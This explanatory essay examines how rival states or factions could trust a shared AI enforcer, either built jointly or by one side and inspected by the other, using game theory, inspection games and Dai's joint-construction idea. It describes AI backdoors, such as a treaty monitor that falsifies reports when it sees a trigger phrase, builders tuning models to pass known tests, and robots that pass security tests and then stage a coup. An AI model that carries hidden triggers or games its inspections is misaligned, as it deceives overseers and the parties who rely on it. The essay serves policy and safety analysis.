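# How rivals can come to trust a shared AI system: building it together, or letting one side build and the other inspect

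## Why two rivals might want one AI system, and why neither would trust it

Two parties with opposed interests can often identify a bargain that would leave both better off than fighting, yet fail to agree to it because neither can be sure the other will keep its side. For example, two states might both want to cap their arsenals and divide a disputed sea, but each suspects that the other will rearm once it has the advantage, and no court or police force has authority over them. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that the two could entrust the agreement to a shared system, meaning an AI system that both sides rely on to carry out or enforce the terms. It might monitor the arsenals, and perhaps control weapons of its own to punish a breach. But whoever builds the system has a motive to rig it.

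### The commitment problem

The standard account of why good bargains fail is a political science paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which starts from the fact that wars are destructive and yet recur. Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, that A would win a war with probability p, and that fighting would do harm worth a to A and b to B. If neither has a taste for gambling, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. If the states are equally strong and fighting would do each of them harm worth a tenth of the prize, that means any share from 0.4 to 0.6. Such a range exists whenever fighting does any harm, so the puzzle is why states sometimes fail to settle.

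Fearon found two answers convincing. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and have reason to bluff about them, so they misjudge each other. The second is the commitment problem, in which both states know of a bargain they prefer to war but cannot reach it because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Meeting repeatedly usually gives people a reason to keep their promises, but it doesn't help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly once may be dead. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose A wins with probability f when it attacks and s when it defends, and that A and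 B would lose a and b, respectively, by fighting. A needs a share of at least f − a to keep from attacking, while B will accept A having at most s + b. If f − s is greater than a + b, no division satisfies both.

Shifting power does similar damage, and this problem bears most on AI. In Fearon's model, with illustrative numbers, two states divide the same prize every year, and each values next year's prize at nine tenths of this year's. A war costs each side one full year's prize, and the winner takes the prize for good. A would win a war today with probability 0.3 and, from next year on, with probability 0.7. If they fight now, A can expect the equivalent of 2 years' prizes and B can expect 6. Both would prefer a permanent division of 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B, which would give them 3 and 7. Next year, however, A will be strong enough to demand 80 per cent, and B will be just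 willing to accept. The most that A can credibly offer now is therefore the whole prize this year and a fifth of it every year after, which is worth only 2.8 to B, so B fights. In general, B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on the next year, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and from next year on, and b is B's cost of war in years' prizes.

B fears the terms it would have to accept later to keep the peace, even if it doesn't believe that A is wicked or would ever attack. Fearon partly explains the Winter War of 1939 this way. In his account, the Finns refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because they could not trust him not to use the advantage to press for more.

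Later work has adjusted the theory without discarding it. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that can't be divided, which Fearon had treated as a separate and weaker explanation, are commitment problems too. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a given dispute ends in war. On that view, a commitment problem explains how a good bargain can fail but does not predict that it will.

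Powerful AI could make the problem much worse. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could credibly promise its rivals if it seemed likely to acquire such AI well before they did. They describe a "power shift problem", in which the penalty for breaking a promise looks heavy today but may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Governments also change their aims and personnel, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the people who made it. Patell and Guest think credible restraint is hard to achieve if rivals are certain that such a shift is coming, and more feasible if they are not.

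### An AI system as the enforcer

In the worked example, an enforcer able to hold A to its 30 per cent would be worth 1 to each state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggested in *AGI and Lock-in* that parties who disagree deeply about values, but can accept a compromise, might create such an enforcer by jointly designing AI systems that embody the compromise and giving them the power to enforce it, including military power. They present the idea as speculation, in only a few sentences of a long report on whether institutions could last for millions of years.

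Rivals might prefer an AI system to a court or a joint army because judges and generals have ambitions of their own, and they die and are replaced by people with other views. Finnveden and his co-authors argued that a digital system could keep an exact record of its goals, with error correction to prevent corruption, and that its makers could test it in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. Their argument assumes that AI can do any relevant task as well as a person can, and that someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They granted that nobody had solved it, but thought it could probably be solved with enough time and effort.

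*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, develops the same idea. Inside a country, people sign contracts because they expect the state to punish whoever breaks them. The American states created an enforcer over themselves when they federated. Rival powers have never trusted a global institution enough to let it hold the weapons that would bind them, and the essay proposes AI for that role. It concedes that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, and that every means of checking the system needs checking in turn. But it argues that the parties do not need perfect verification, only enough to make the deal better than the alternative. That seems right, though it leaves open how much verification two hostile parties can get.

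*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more modest scheme, with no common enforcer. Each state keeps its own AI agents, which follow its orders unless an order would breach a designated treaty, so neither state hands weapons to a joint machine. But each still has to convince the other that its agents will refuse such orders, which again raises the question of what is inside the system.

### What each side stands to gain and lose

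*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of two factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each faction values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 from the race.

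They can do better by compromising, because neither cares equally about every part of what it wants. The ecologists may value the variety of species and the large, majestic animals far more than the termites. The welfarists could then remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of everything. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60, a sure gain of 10 over the race. Both sides gain even if the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, since one standard bargaining rule gives them about 88 instead of 80 and the welfarists about 34 instead of 20. These figures leave out any damage from the struggle itself, which would make compromise look better still. But two factions gain nothing from compromise if their goals are wholly incompatible and neither is averse to risk, and a faction that values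 the second half of the world more than the first would rather gamble.

Suppose the welfarists build the system that will administer the compromise, and hide in it an instruction to clear the remaining habitats once the ecologists have given up their means of resistance. On the day of signing, the rigged system looks the same as an honest one. The ecologists believe they are trading 50 for 60, but they will end up with 0 and the welfarists with 100. The ecologists gain 10 from the compromise only if the system is what it seems to be, and the same payoffs determine how unlikely rigging must be before a cautious faction should accept. Tomasik notes that all such trades depend on robust ways of making and keeping compromises. Peaceful societies have these, such as contract law, but AI development mostly lacks them, and the lack is worst where one faction ends up in control with no opposition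 left.

### What there is to inspect

If the shared system were an ordinary computer program, an inspector could at least read its source code, the instructions that people wrote for it. A program that overlooked A's violations would need some line that treated A differently. A patient inspector might find that line, though clever programmers can disguise such lines.

The source code of a modern AI system is comparatively short and mainly lays out the structure of a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic operations. What the network does depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that fix how strongly each part of the web acts on the next. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They usually start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, works out which direction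 of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves every weight a little that way, over and over. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, known as post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training. A dishonest builder could therefore interfere with the examples, the training code, the later refinement, or the finished weights.

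A trained network can't be read like a program. A single weight means nothing by itself, because it affects many behaviours and combines with many other weights to produce each one. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but they have no general way to determine from its weights everything it will do. Two parties could therefore hold identical copies of the weights and still disagree about whether the system is fair.

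How far an inspector gets also depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the usual distinctions:

- Black-box access allows an inspector to put inputs to the model and study its outputs, and nothing more.
- White-box access opens up the whole model: the weights, the internal activity as it handles an input, and the ability to train it further to see what comes out. Grey-box access covers the partial arrangements in between.
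- Outside-the-box access covers how the developer made the model, including the source code, the training data and the results of internal tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders who assess the leading companies' models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Those outsiders are not the developer's enemies, so a rival state would presumably have to bargain hard to get more access than they do.

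The inspector most needs to find Trojans, also known as backdoors. A Trojan is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a system to benefit themselves, and that appears only under conditions they know. For example, an AI system monitoring a treaty might count missiles correctly for years, until a certain phrase in a routine message causes it to report one side's silos as empty.

An accidental flaw can do as much harm, but it is easier to test for. Suppose a monitor misreads one satellite photograph in a thousand. A test on 5,000 photographs like those it will meet in service will expose the fault with a probability above 99 per cent, and an honest builder will be glad to hear of it. The same test reveals almost nothing about a Trojan whose trigger no tester would think to include. Guessing will not find the trigger either, because ten words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form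 about 10⁴⁷ different phrases. Casper and colleagues give a similar reason, the number of possible inputs, for why black-box methods are unreliable at detecting backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An inspector who finds something odd may still be unable to prove intent, since the builder can always call it a mistake.

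The parties could make a shared system by joint construction or by build-and-inspect. Both methods need a specification, an agreed statement of what the system must and must not do. If the deal collapses, each party has a fallback, which for Tomasik's factions is the race and its expected 50. In joint construction, a kind of procedure that the computer engineer Wei Dai has proposed, the parties agree on a design and watch every step as the system is built. In build-and-inspect, one party makes the system and the other examines it before accepting it, perhaps with the help of the training record, which contains the data, code, random seeds and saved intermediate versions from the model's training. Build-and-inspect fails if the inspector misses a Trojan or if the builder cannot make a system that works. The second risk is most worrying when the builder is the weaker party, meaning the side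 that knows less about designing and examining AI systems, regardless of its army or wealth.

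## Deciding who builds and who inspects

Rivals who want a shared system have to decide who will build it. The arrangement they can accept depends largely on how large the gap in skill is between them.

| Arrangement | Main danger | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | One side slips in a bias that the other fails to notice | Both sides can follow every step of the work, and each can tolerate what the other learns by watching |
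| The stronger party builds, the weaker inspects | An unseen Trojan | After a clean inspection, the chance that a Trojan remains is low (at most 1 in 6 in the example below) |
| The weaker party builds, the stronger inspects | A system that does not work | The system is very likely to work (at least 5 in 6 in the example), or its failures show before anyone depends on it |
| No deal | The race or war itself | Every other arrangement leaves at least one side worse off than fighting |

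The jointly designed enforcer that Finnveden and his co-authors imagined belongs in the top row. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers AI systems that together build an arbitrator to check whether their promises to each other are sincere. Leskelä expects them to be fairly confident that none of them can secretly bias it, provided they are similarly capable. If they aren't, the less capable one can't understand the work it is watching, and joint construction becomes something close to the second row.

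Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, illustrates the danger in that second row with military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup once they are in service. Reversing the roles lets the side more likely to find such a danger do the inspecting, but leaves the building to the side more likely to fail at it.

### The inspector's calculation

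Tomasik's payoffs (60 for the compromise, 50 for the race, 100 for victory and 0 for defeat) show how much risk an inspector can take. If the chance that the system on offer contains a Trojan is p, accepting it is worth 60(1 − p) to the inspector and refusing it is worth 50, so the inspector should accept only if p is at most 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The limit is this low because the compromise gives the inspector only 10 more than the race would, while a Trojan gives 50 less. If the compromise were worth 80, the limit would rise to 3/8.

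What p is after an inspection depends on two other numbers: q, the chance that the builder planted a Trojan in the first place, and the detection rate d. Take 1,000 builders, of whom 300 plant a Trojan, and an inspection that finds half the Trojans and never raises a false alarm. It stops 150 rigged systems and passes the other 150 along with 700 honest ones. Of the 850 systems that pass, 17.6 per cent are rigged, which is slightly too many. In general,

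p = q(1 − d)/(1 − qd),

and for p to be no more than 1/6, d must be at least (6q − 1)/(5q). With q = 0.3, the inspector needs a detection rate of at least 0.53. With q = 0.5 it needs 0.80, and with q = 0.9 it needs 0.98. An inspector who puts q below 1/6 could accept the system without looking at it.

Real inspections also flag honest systems. If that happens with probability α, the chance of a Trojan after a clean result becomes

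p = q(1 − d)/[q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − α)].

With a false alarm rate of 0.2, the required detection rate rises modestly, from 0.53 to 0.63 when q is 0.3 and from 0.80 to 0.84 when q is 0.5. But an inspector could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting every system, so d is informative only alongside the false alarm rate.

False alarms do more harm by destroying good deals. With q = 0.3 and d = 0.8, the whole procedure is worth 54 to the inspector if there are no false alarms, counting 50 for every system it turns down. A false alarm rate of 0.2 lowers that to 52.6, which removes about a third of the gain over the race. Also, 37 per cent of the flagged systems would have been built honestly, so their builders would have some reason to protest.

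When the weaker party builds, the corresponding risk is that the system doesn't work. If a failure is worth 0 to both sides, perhaps because they have already disarmed when the enforcer breaks down, a system that works with probability s is worth 60s, so s must be at least 5/6 to match their fallback of 50. The two risks compound, so if there is also a 10 per cent chance that a Trojan has got past the stronger party, that party needs s to be at least 0.93. A failure found in trials is much less serious, since the parties can return to their fallback, less whatever time and money they have spent.

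### What the builder stands to gain by cheating

An honest builder gets 60. One who plants a Trojan gets 100 if the inspector misses it. If discovery sends both sides back to the race, which is worth 50 to the builder, planting a Trojan yields 100 − 50d on average, where d is the probability that the inspector finds it. That exceeds 60 when d is below 0.8. If discovery leaves the builder with nothing, the average is 100(1 − d), which exceeds 60 only when d is below 0.4.

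Both figures are cases of a general rule for arms control that the mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus derived in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004). A state will comply if the detection rate exceeds its gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from a detected one. Here the gain is 40. The loss is 10 if discovery leads back to the race and 60 if the state loses everything, so the thresholds are 40/50 and 40/100.

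The rule also explains why another recent calculation looks much more hopeful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the economist Li Gan, models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, in which either might secretly continue. In its main example, a detection rate of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 over what it would get by cooperating, while one whose rival finds out in time loses 1.5. Tomasik's factions, by contrast, have much to gain and little to lose. Gan also points out that a detection rate just high enough to deter cheating wouldn't reliably stop it, since 68 per cent of any secret breakouts attempted would still succeed.

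That caveat also matters for shared systems. An inspector who relies on a severe penalty and a detection rate of 0.4 is safe if the builder makes the same calculation and reaches the same answer. If the builder might plant a Trojan anyway, out of fanaticism or overconfidence, the inspector can accept a clean system only if q is at most 0.25.

The severe penalty also seems hard to enforce. A company that sells rigged chips can be fined and lose its contract, but two rivals with no court above them would need the builder to make itself vulnerable to the inspector beforehand, for instance by disarming first. False alarms add another problem. If the builder loses everything whenever it is flagged, an honest builder can expect 60(1 − α), which is less than the race would give once the false-alarm rate α exceeds 1/6, so honest builders would decline to build. False alarms also weaken the incentive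 to be honest. At a rate of 0.2, they raise the detection rate needed to make planting unprofitable from 0.8 to 0.84 under the mild penalty and from 0.4 to 0.52 under the severe one.

All of this assumes an even race. In Tomasik's lopsided case, the favourite can expect about 88 from the compromise and 80 from racing, while the underdog can expect 34 and 20. As inspector, the underdog could accept a 41 per cent chance of a Trojan because it has so little to lose, but the favourite could accept only 9 per cent. As builder, if discovery led back to the race, the favourite would stop planting Trojans once d reached 0.6, while the underdog would continue until d reached 0.825. On these numbers, the favourite should build and the underdog should inspect. Unfortunately, the favourite in a race to develop AI is probably also the stronger party, so the inspector would be the side less likely to raise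 d even to 0.6.

### Why suspicion can't be separated from detection

The inspector cannot treat q, the chance that the builder plants a Trojan, as fixed, because the builder's choice depends on the detection rate, d. With q fixed at 0.3, a detection rate of 0.53 seemed to be enough for the inspector to accept a system that passes inspection. But if the only consequence of discovery is a return to the race, a builder who expects the inspector to accept any such system does better by planting a Trojan whenever d is below 0.8. At 0.53, that builder would plant one every time, so q would be 1 and a clean result would mean only that the inspector had missed the Trojan. An inspector who realises this will refuse the deal.

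The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) called this kind of mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who found a footprint and realised that he was no longer playing against nature alone. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* compares going out when it might rain with speeding when the police might be near. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people leave the house, so they can base their decision on a forecast. But the police respond to how much people speed, which changes the chance of meeting a patrol. A builder likewise responds to what the inspector does, so an inspector who plugs in q = 0.3 from past experience is wrongly treating q as fixed.

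The theory of inspection games deals with opponents who respond in this way. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) introduced such games with Cold War arms agreements in mind. Often neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checks, the other side complies. Checking then wastes money, so the inspector stops. The other side then gains by cheating, so the inspector starts again. The solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options, so neither can do better by changing its own probabilities.

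Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. With an illustrative fare of 3, fine of 60 and cost of 1.50 per check, inspectors check one passenger in 20, since at that rate dodging costs as much on average as paying. Passengers dodge one time in 40, since at that rate the fines just cover the cost of the checks. Munich's actual rate of checking was close to what the theory predicts, but its treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A builder who has learned how the inspector tests for Trojans has the same advantage.

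Suppose the inspector of a shared system can choose whether to inspect. Inspecting lowers its payoff by 2 and has a detection rate of 0.9, with no false alarms. If discovery leads back to the race, the inspector will inspect with probability 0.89, which makes planting worth exactly 60 to the builder. The builder will plant with probability q = 0.044, which makes the expected benefit of inspecting equal to the 2 the inspector gives up. Perfect detection would lower q to 0.04, while doubling the inspector's loss from inspecting would double q. So q depends on the detection rate and on that loss, and isn't a fixed trait of the builder that the inspector could look up beforehand.

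Oddly, harsher penalties for the builder can make a Trojan more likely to get through. If the builder loses everything when a Trojan is discovered, q stays at 0.044, because what the inspector stands to gain or lose has not changed. But the inspector now examines the system only 44 per cent of the time, so the chance that a Trojan gets through rises from 0.9 per cent to 2.7 per cent. This is an instance of a result that Tsebelis proved for policing, that larger fines don't change how often people commit crimes but reduce how often the police enforce the law. He allows that heavier penalties may reduce crime in the short run, until the police adjust.

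Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis debated this result in *Crime and Punishment* (1990), where Bianco argued that the game should be treated as repeated. That seems a fair point about traffic police, but handing over the means of enforcement is closer to a single round, because a party that accepts a rigged system may be unable to play again.

An inspector can escape the mixed equilibrium by committing to inspections in advance. In a version of the game with false alarms, Avenhaus finds that a state will sometimes cheat if the inspector can decide each time whether to verify, because the inspector has little reason to check an honest state when doing so yields only false alarms. If the inspector always verifies, and credibly announces beforehand how sensitive its tests will be, the state complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) contains a similar result for an inspector with a limited number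 of visits over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as visits remain. This suggests writing inspections into the agreement for a shared system, so that the weaker party can't later be persuaded to drop them as an unnecessary expense. Commitment doesn't help an inspector whose best test falls short of the builder's threshold.

### Numbers that nobody can supply

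The detection rate also depends partly on what the builder chooses to do. Hardware engineers face the same problem with chips from foreign factories. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a buyer who can test for only some of the possible kinds of Trojan, and assumes that a test for the right kind always finds it. If there are 20 equally harmful kinds and the buyer can test for five, its best plan is to pick the five at random, which gives a detection rate of 25 per cent. If the manufacturer finds out which five, it can insert a different kind, and the rate falls to zero. The manufacturer in the model always inserts a Trojan, so the model can help an inspector choose its tests but gives no estimate of q.

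The same reasoning applies to separate parts of an inspection. A builder might interfere with the data, the training code or the hardware, and each route has its own checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes the probability of detecting a violation to be roughly that of the least effective set of checks, since a rational cheater will choose the route where discovery is least likely. If the checks on three such routes had detection probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, d would be about 0.4. This simplification ignores the possibility that some routes are harder for the builder to use and that it might spread small violations over several of them.

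Researchers can measure how often an inspection finds Trojans they planted themselves, but nobody knows how to turn that into a rate for Trojans that a hostile state has designed to evade that inspection. Deterrence also depends on what the builder believes d to be. A stronger party that has rehearsed against copies of the weaker party's tests may know the true figure better than the inspector does. An inspector will fail to deter a builder that underestimates it, while overestimation may let a weak inspector deter builders until one of them hides a Trojan and gets away with it.

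There is no better basis for estimating q. Rival powers have never offered each other a shared system of this kind, so there is no record of how often they rig one, and records from other treaties would involve builders who faced different inspections and temptations. The chance that a weaker builder succeeds at something nobody has yet made is nearly as hard to estimate. The payoffs are also guesses. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to a country's survival and to its control over the future, and Tomasik's 60 and 50 are no better supported. The formulas are still useful for showing which disagreements matter. For example, two advisers who estimate q at 0.05 and 0.15 can agree to accept, while two who estimate d at 0.7 and 0.85 may be on opposite sides of the builder's threshold.

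### Bostrom on treaties between machine intelligences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers both joint design and inspection in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks how powers that already have advanced AI might unite by treaty. The first obstacle he discusses is verification. Inspectors cost money and may steal secrets. Better technology would help them, but it would also help those with something to hide, because designing a weapon or a new AI in software may leave little physical trace.

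Bostrom considers reliable lie detection as a remedy but notes that a leader could evade it by ordering subordinates to cheat and to conceal it even from the leader, then having the memory of giving the order erased. States could respond by agreeing to regular tests of whether their officials intend to break any present or future treaty. Ideally, these tests would start before anyone had a chance to prepare the trick unobserved. An inspector who first sees a shared AI system when it is finished has the same difficulty, because the builders could already have hidden something in it.

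Detection alone may not be enough if the violator gains so much that it no longer cares how others respond. For that case, Bostrom proposes an independent agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against its own signatories. The signatories would have to trust the agency, and he suggests they might if they all jointly oversaw its design. This depends on good techniques for giving an AI the motives its makers intend. He adds that such an agency would in effect be a singleton, his word for a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. He also notes that its makers might be superintelligent by then, which would improve their chances of designing it correctly.

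In discussing bargaining, he suggests that some machine intelligences might be able to bind themselves unbreakably to a course of action and let their negotiating partners confirm it. An AI could modify itself and then give observers read-only access to its source code, he suggests in an endnote. An AI with a more opaque design might publicly apply some method of changing its own motives, or an outside agency might enforce its commitment. In another endnote, he warns that an arbitrary AI could have hidden compartments that are very hard to discover, whereas an AI designed to be transparent could be inspected more thoroughly. If the AI were a trained network, its source code would reveal much less than the term suggests.

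Bostrom does not think confirmable promises would always make deals fairer. An agent that moves first could bind itself to reject any split that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains, leaving the others to choose between 1 per cent and nothing. The others might protect themselves by committing first to refuse unfair offers, but that also gives an advantage to whoever moves first.

He recommends joint oversight for an enforcer that all the parties will share, and inspection for promises an agent makes about its own conduct. He doesn't compare the two as ways of making the same system, or discuss what the parties should do if one of them is much less able than the other to understand the design it is overseeing.

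## Building one system together under mutual watch

Bostrom suggests that an AI could let others read its source code, but the readers couldn't tell whether that was the code the machine runs. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a question on LessWrong, points out that sending someone a copy of a program is easy, but proving what a system is running now, or will run in the future, is much harder. One reply treats what a system is running as an ordinary fact that an observer can measure, for example by attaching a debugging tool to the processor and copying out its memory. But a suspicious observer would then have to trust the tool and know that this was the processor that mattered.

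### Rebuilding a machine in front of a witness

Tim Freeman proposed a way around this on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. Suppose machine A wants to prove to machine B that it runs a program S. A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, A′, and both A and B monitor its construction to check that it will run S. A then gives A′ all its resources and shuts down. B doesn't have to examine A, which might be hiding something, because B watched A′ being built.

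In *trade or merge?*, a message to the same list, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds a permanent one, since the people who run a company don't always serve its owners. Dai thought AIs could avoid that problem by creating a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and handing over all their information and assets to it. They would have to verify the new AI only while building it, which seemed to Dai much easier than working out what an existing AI is running.

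In 2009 Dai combined the two ideas under the name "secure joint construction". Freeman's procedure needs only one change, which is that B also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine. The full sequence has four steps:

1. The parties exchange proposals until they agree on the algorithm that the new machine will use to make decisions.
2. They build the machine together, and each monitors the work to make sure that the machine will run that algorithm.
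3. Each party transfers its resources to the machine.
4. The old systems shut down.

From then on, no court has to enforce the agreement, because the only machine that still has any resources carries it out. Dai compared this to two people who program a robot together and give it everything they own before they die.

Two states would not shut themselves down, but they might have the shared system monitor their arsenals and control the weapons used to punish a breach, then switch off the national systems that used to do those jobs. Each state would still have its factories and engineers, though, and could use them to rebuild what it had given up. Dai's AIs avoid this problem because they hand over everything.

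An essay in Lawfare proposes a joint AI laboratory run by the United States and China. If the two countries only promised to share their best models, either could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior one. The essay argues that both could feel secure if the joint laboratory became and remained the best in the world. A similar problem seems to remain, since either country could still keep some of its best staff and computers for a secret project.

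### Two games with the same solutions

Dai conjectured that AIs can cooperate in all the same ways whether they merge or read each other's code. AIs that knew each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision algorithm, which would in effect make them a single machine spread over several places. Commenters on Dai's post made the conjecture precise by comparing two games.

In the merge game, each player submits a joint plan for what both players will do and a fallback for what that player will do alone. If the joint plans match, the players follow them; otherwise, each player follows their own fallback.

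In the source-swapping game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The rules allow only programs that always finish, because two programs that each simulate the other before deciding might run forever.

Both games are built on an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals can each cooperate by disarming or defect by secretly keeping their weapons. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever one side does, the other does better by defecting, so without an enforcer both defect and get 1. That is also each side's security value, the most it can guarantee itself regardless of what the other does.

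In the merge game, both rivals can submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". If B submits any other plan, A defects and B gets at most 1 instead of 3. So B has no reason to change its submission, and neither does A.

In the source-swapping game, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else gets a payoff of at most 1. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) first showed that such a program makes cooperation stable.

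The argument works for any two-player game in which the players can randomise. In either game, a player can guarantee itself at least its security value. In the merge game, it can submit a plan that the other player won't match, with its own safest strategy as the fallback. In the source-swapping game, it can submit a program that plays the safest strategy without looking at the other program. The players can also enforce any outcome that gives each of them at least its security value, because each can threaten to hold the other down to that value if it deviates. The threat is credible even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it, because the machine or program carries it out automatically.

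Randomising matters because some games reward whoever moves second. Suppose A wins 1 from B if two coins show the same face, and B wins 1 from A if they don't. A player loses 1 if it has to show its coin first and wins 1 if it can wait, so it isn't obvious which figure to call its security value. If it tosses its coin, it gets 0 on average in either position. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the two figures are equal in every finite two-player game once players can randomise.

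The moves a player chooses in the merge game can be very crude, but the theory of source-swapping is older. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 theorem that programs that randomise independently can sustain a set of payoffs if and only if independent randomising can produce those payoffs and each player gets at least its security value.

Neither game guarantees cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if a pair of definite moves is stable in the original game, two programs that ignore each other and make those moves are also stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, so the rivals have to settle on the better outcome themselves.

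As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* points out, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle. If one side's copy had an extra space, both players would defect even though they wanted peace. Researchers have designed more tolerant programs, but joint construction mostly avoids the problem because the parties agree on one text before they build anything.

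### Tossing a coin that neither side can rig

Some good deals require chance. Suppose mutual cooperation paid each side only 2 instead of 3. The best equal deal would then be to toss a coin to decide which side gets 5 and which gets 0, which averages 2.5 each. If the two sides randomised separately, they would sometimes both cooperate or both defect, and the best equal payoff would be an average of 2.125 each, reached when each cooperates three quarters of the time. Game theorists call play correlated when it depends on a shared random event, such as this coin toss.

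The merge game as first defined can't produce correlated play, because a joint plan only gives each player its own strategy. The players can easily fix this by submitting a lottery over outcomes as their plan and having the joint machine draw the outcome.

Separate programs can also choose at random which player gets the better outcome. Each player submits the same program with a number attached, 0 or 1, and the programs add the two numbers. A gets the better outcome if the total is even, and B gets it if the total is odd. If A picks its number at random, the total is equally likely to be odd or even whatever B picks. Players can get other odds by using a wider range of numbers.

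Dai noticed that this works only if the players submit at the same time. If B sees A's number first, B can choose a number that makes B win. The programs would therefore need a cryptographic way to generate the random number, such as having both sides commit to sealed numbers and then reveal them.

With the joint machine too, both sides need to give up control before it draws the winner, because the loser of the toss gets 0 but could get 1 by walking away. Suppose A would beat B in a war nine times out of ten, and the two agree to roll a ten-sided die with the same odds instead, to avoid the losses of fighting. If nothing binds A to the result, it will fight whenever it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

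### Who hands over first

One commenter objected that the parties can't transfer their resources at exactly the same time. If A goes first, B might keep its weapons and attack the machine, which would by then be A's only defense.

Dai's answer was to program the machine for this case. If B fails to transfer its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted. If A fails to transfer, the machine acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the cooperative deal only if both transfer. In the prisoner's dilemma, this changes the payoffs as follows, with A's payoff first:

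| What the parties do | A machine that always cooperates | Dai's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both transfer | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A transfers, B keeps its weapons and defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Neither transfers, and both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a machine that always cooperates, B gains 2 by cheating, so A would be foolish to go first. With Dai's machine, cheating makes B lose 2 and leaves A no worse off than with no deal.

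This seems a good answer, but the fallback in the machine's program protects A only from cheating that the machine can detect. If B hands over the missiles on its official list and hides twenty more, the machine will record a completed transfer and cooperate, and B will still get its 5.

Formal games also fix the number of players, but real contestants may find ways to add more. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which people submitted short programs to play against each other. Each person could enter up to three, and Filan realised too late that he should have written two of his to help the third. A state might similarly hand over its declared AI systems and keep an undeclared one to work alongside them.

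If a machine is to act exactly as A would, it must contain A's aims and war plans in a form that B can check. B would learn a great deal by reading them, even if the deal then fell through. A cruder fallback, such as returning A's resources, would reveal less but take time, and B might use that time to attack.

Dai's critics and defenders also discussed transferring resources gradually. If each side hands over 1 per cent at a time and stops when the other stops, neither can lose more than about 1 per cent to a cheat. But one commenter argued that this doesn't remove the risk of treachery, and that a method that did would also make a single transfer safe. Some resources, such as a state's alliances, can't be divided. Small steps are also a poor safeguard if some matter much more militarily than others, since giving up a state's last working radar might matter more than all the earlier steps.

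The fourth step has a similar problem, because two old systems that have agreed to shut down together can each wait to see whether the other does. The parties could extend Dai's rule so that the machine treats staying on as a failure to transfer.

### What to agree on

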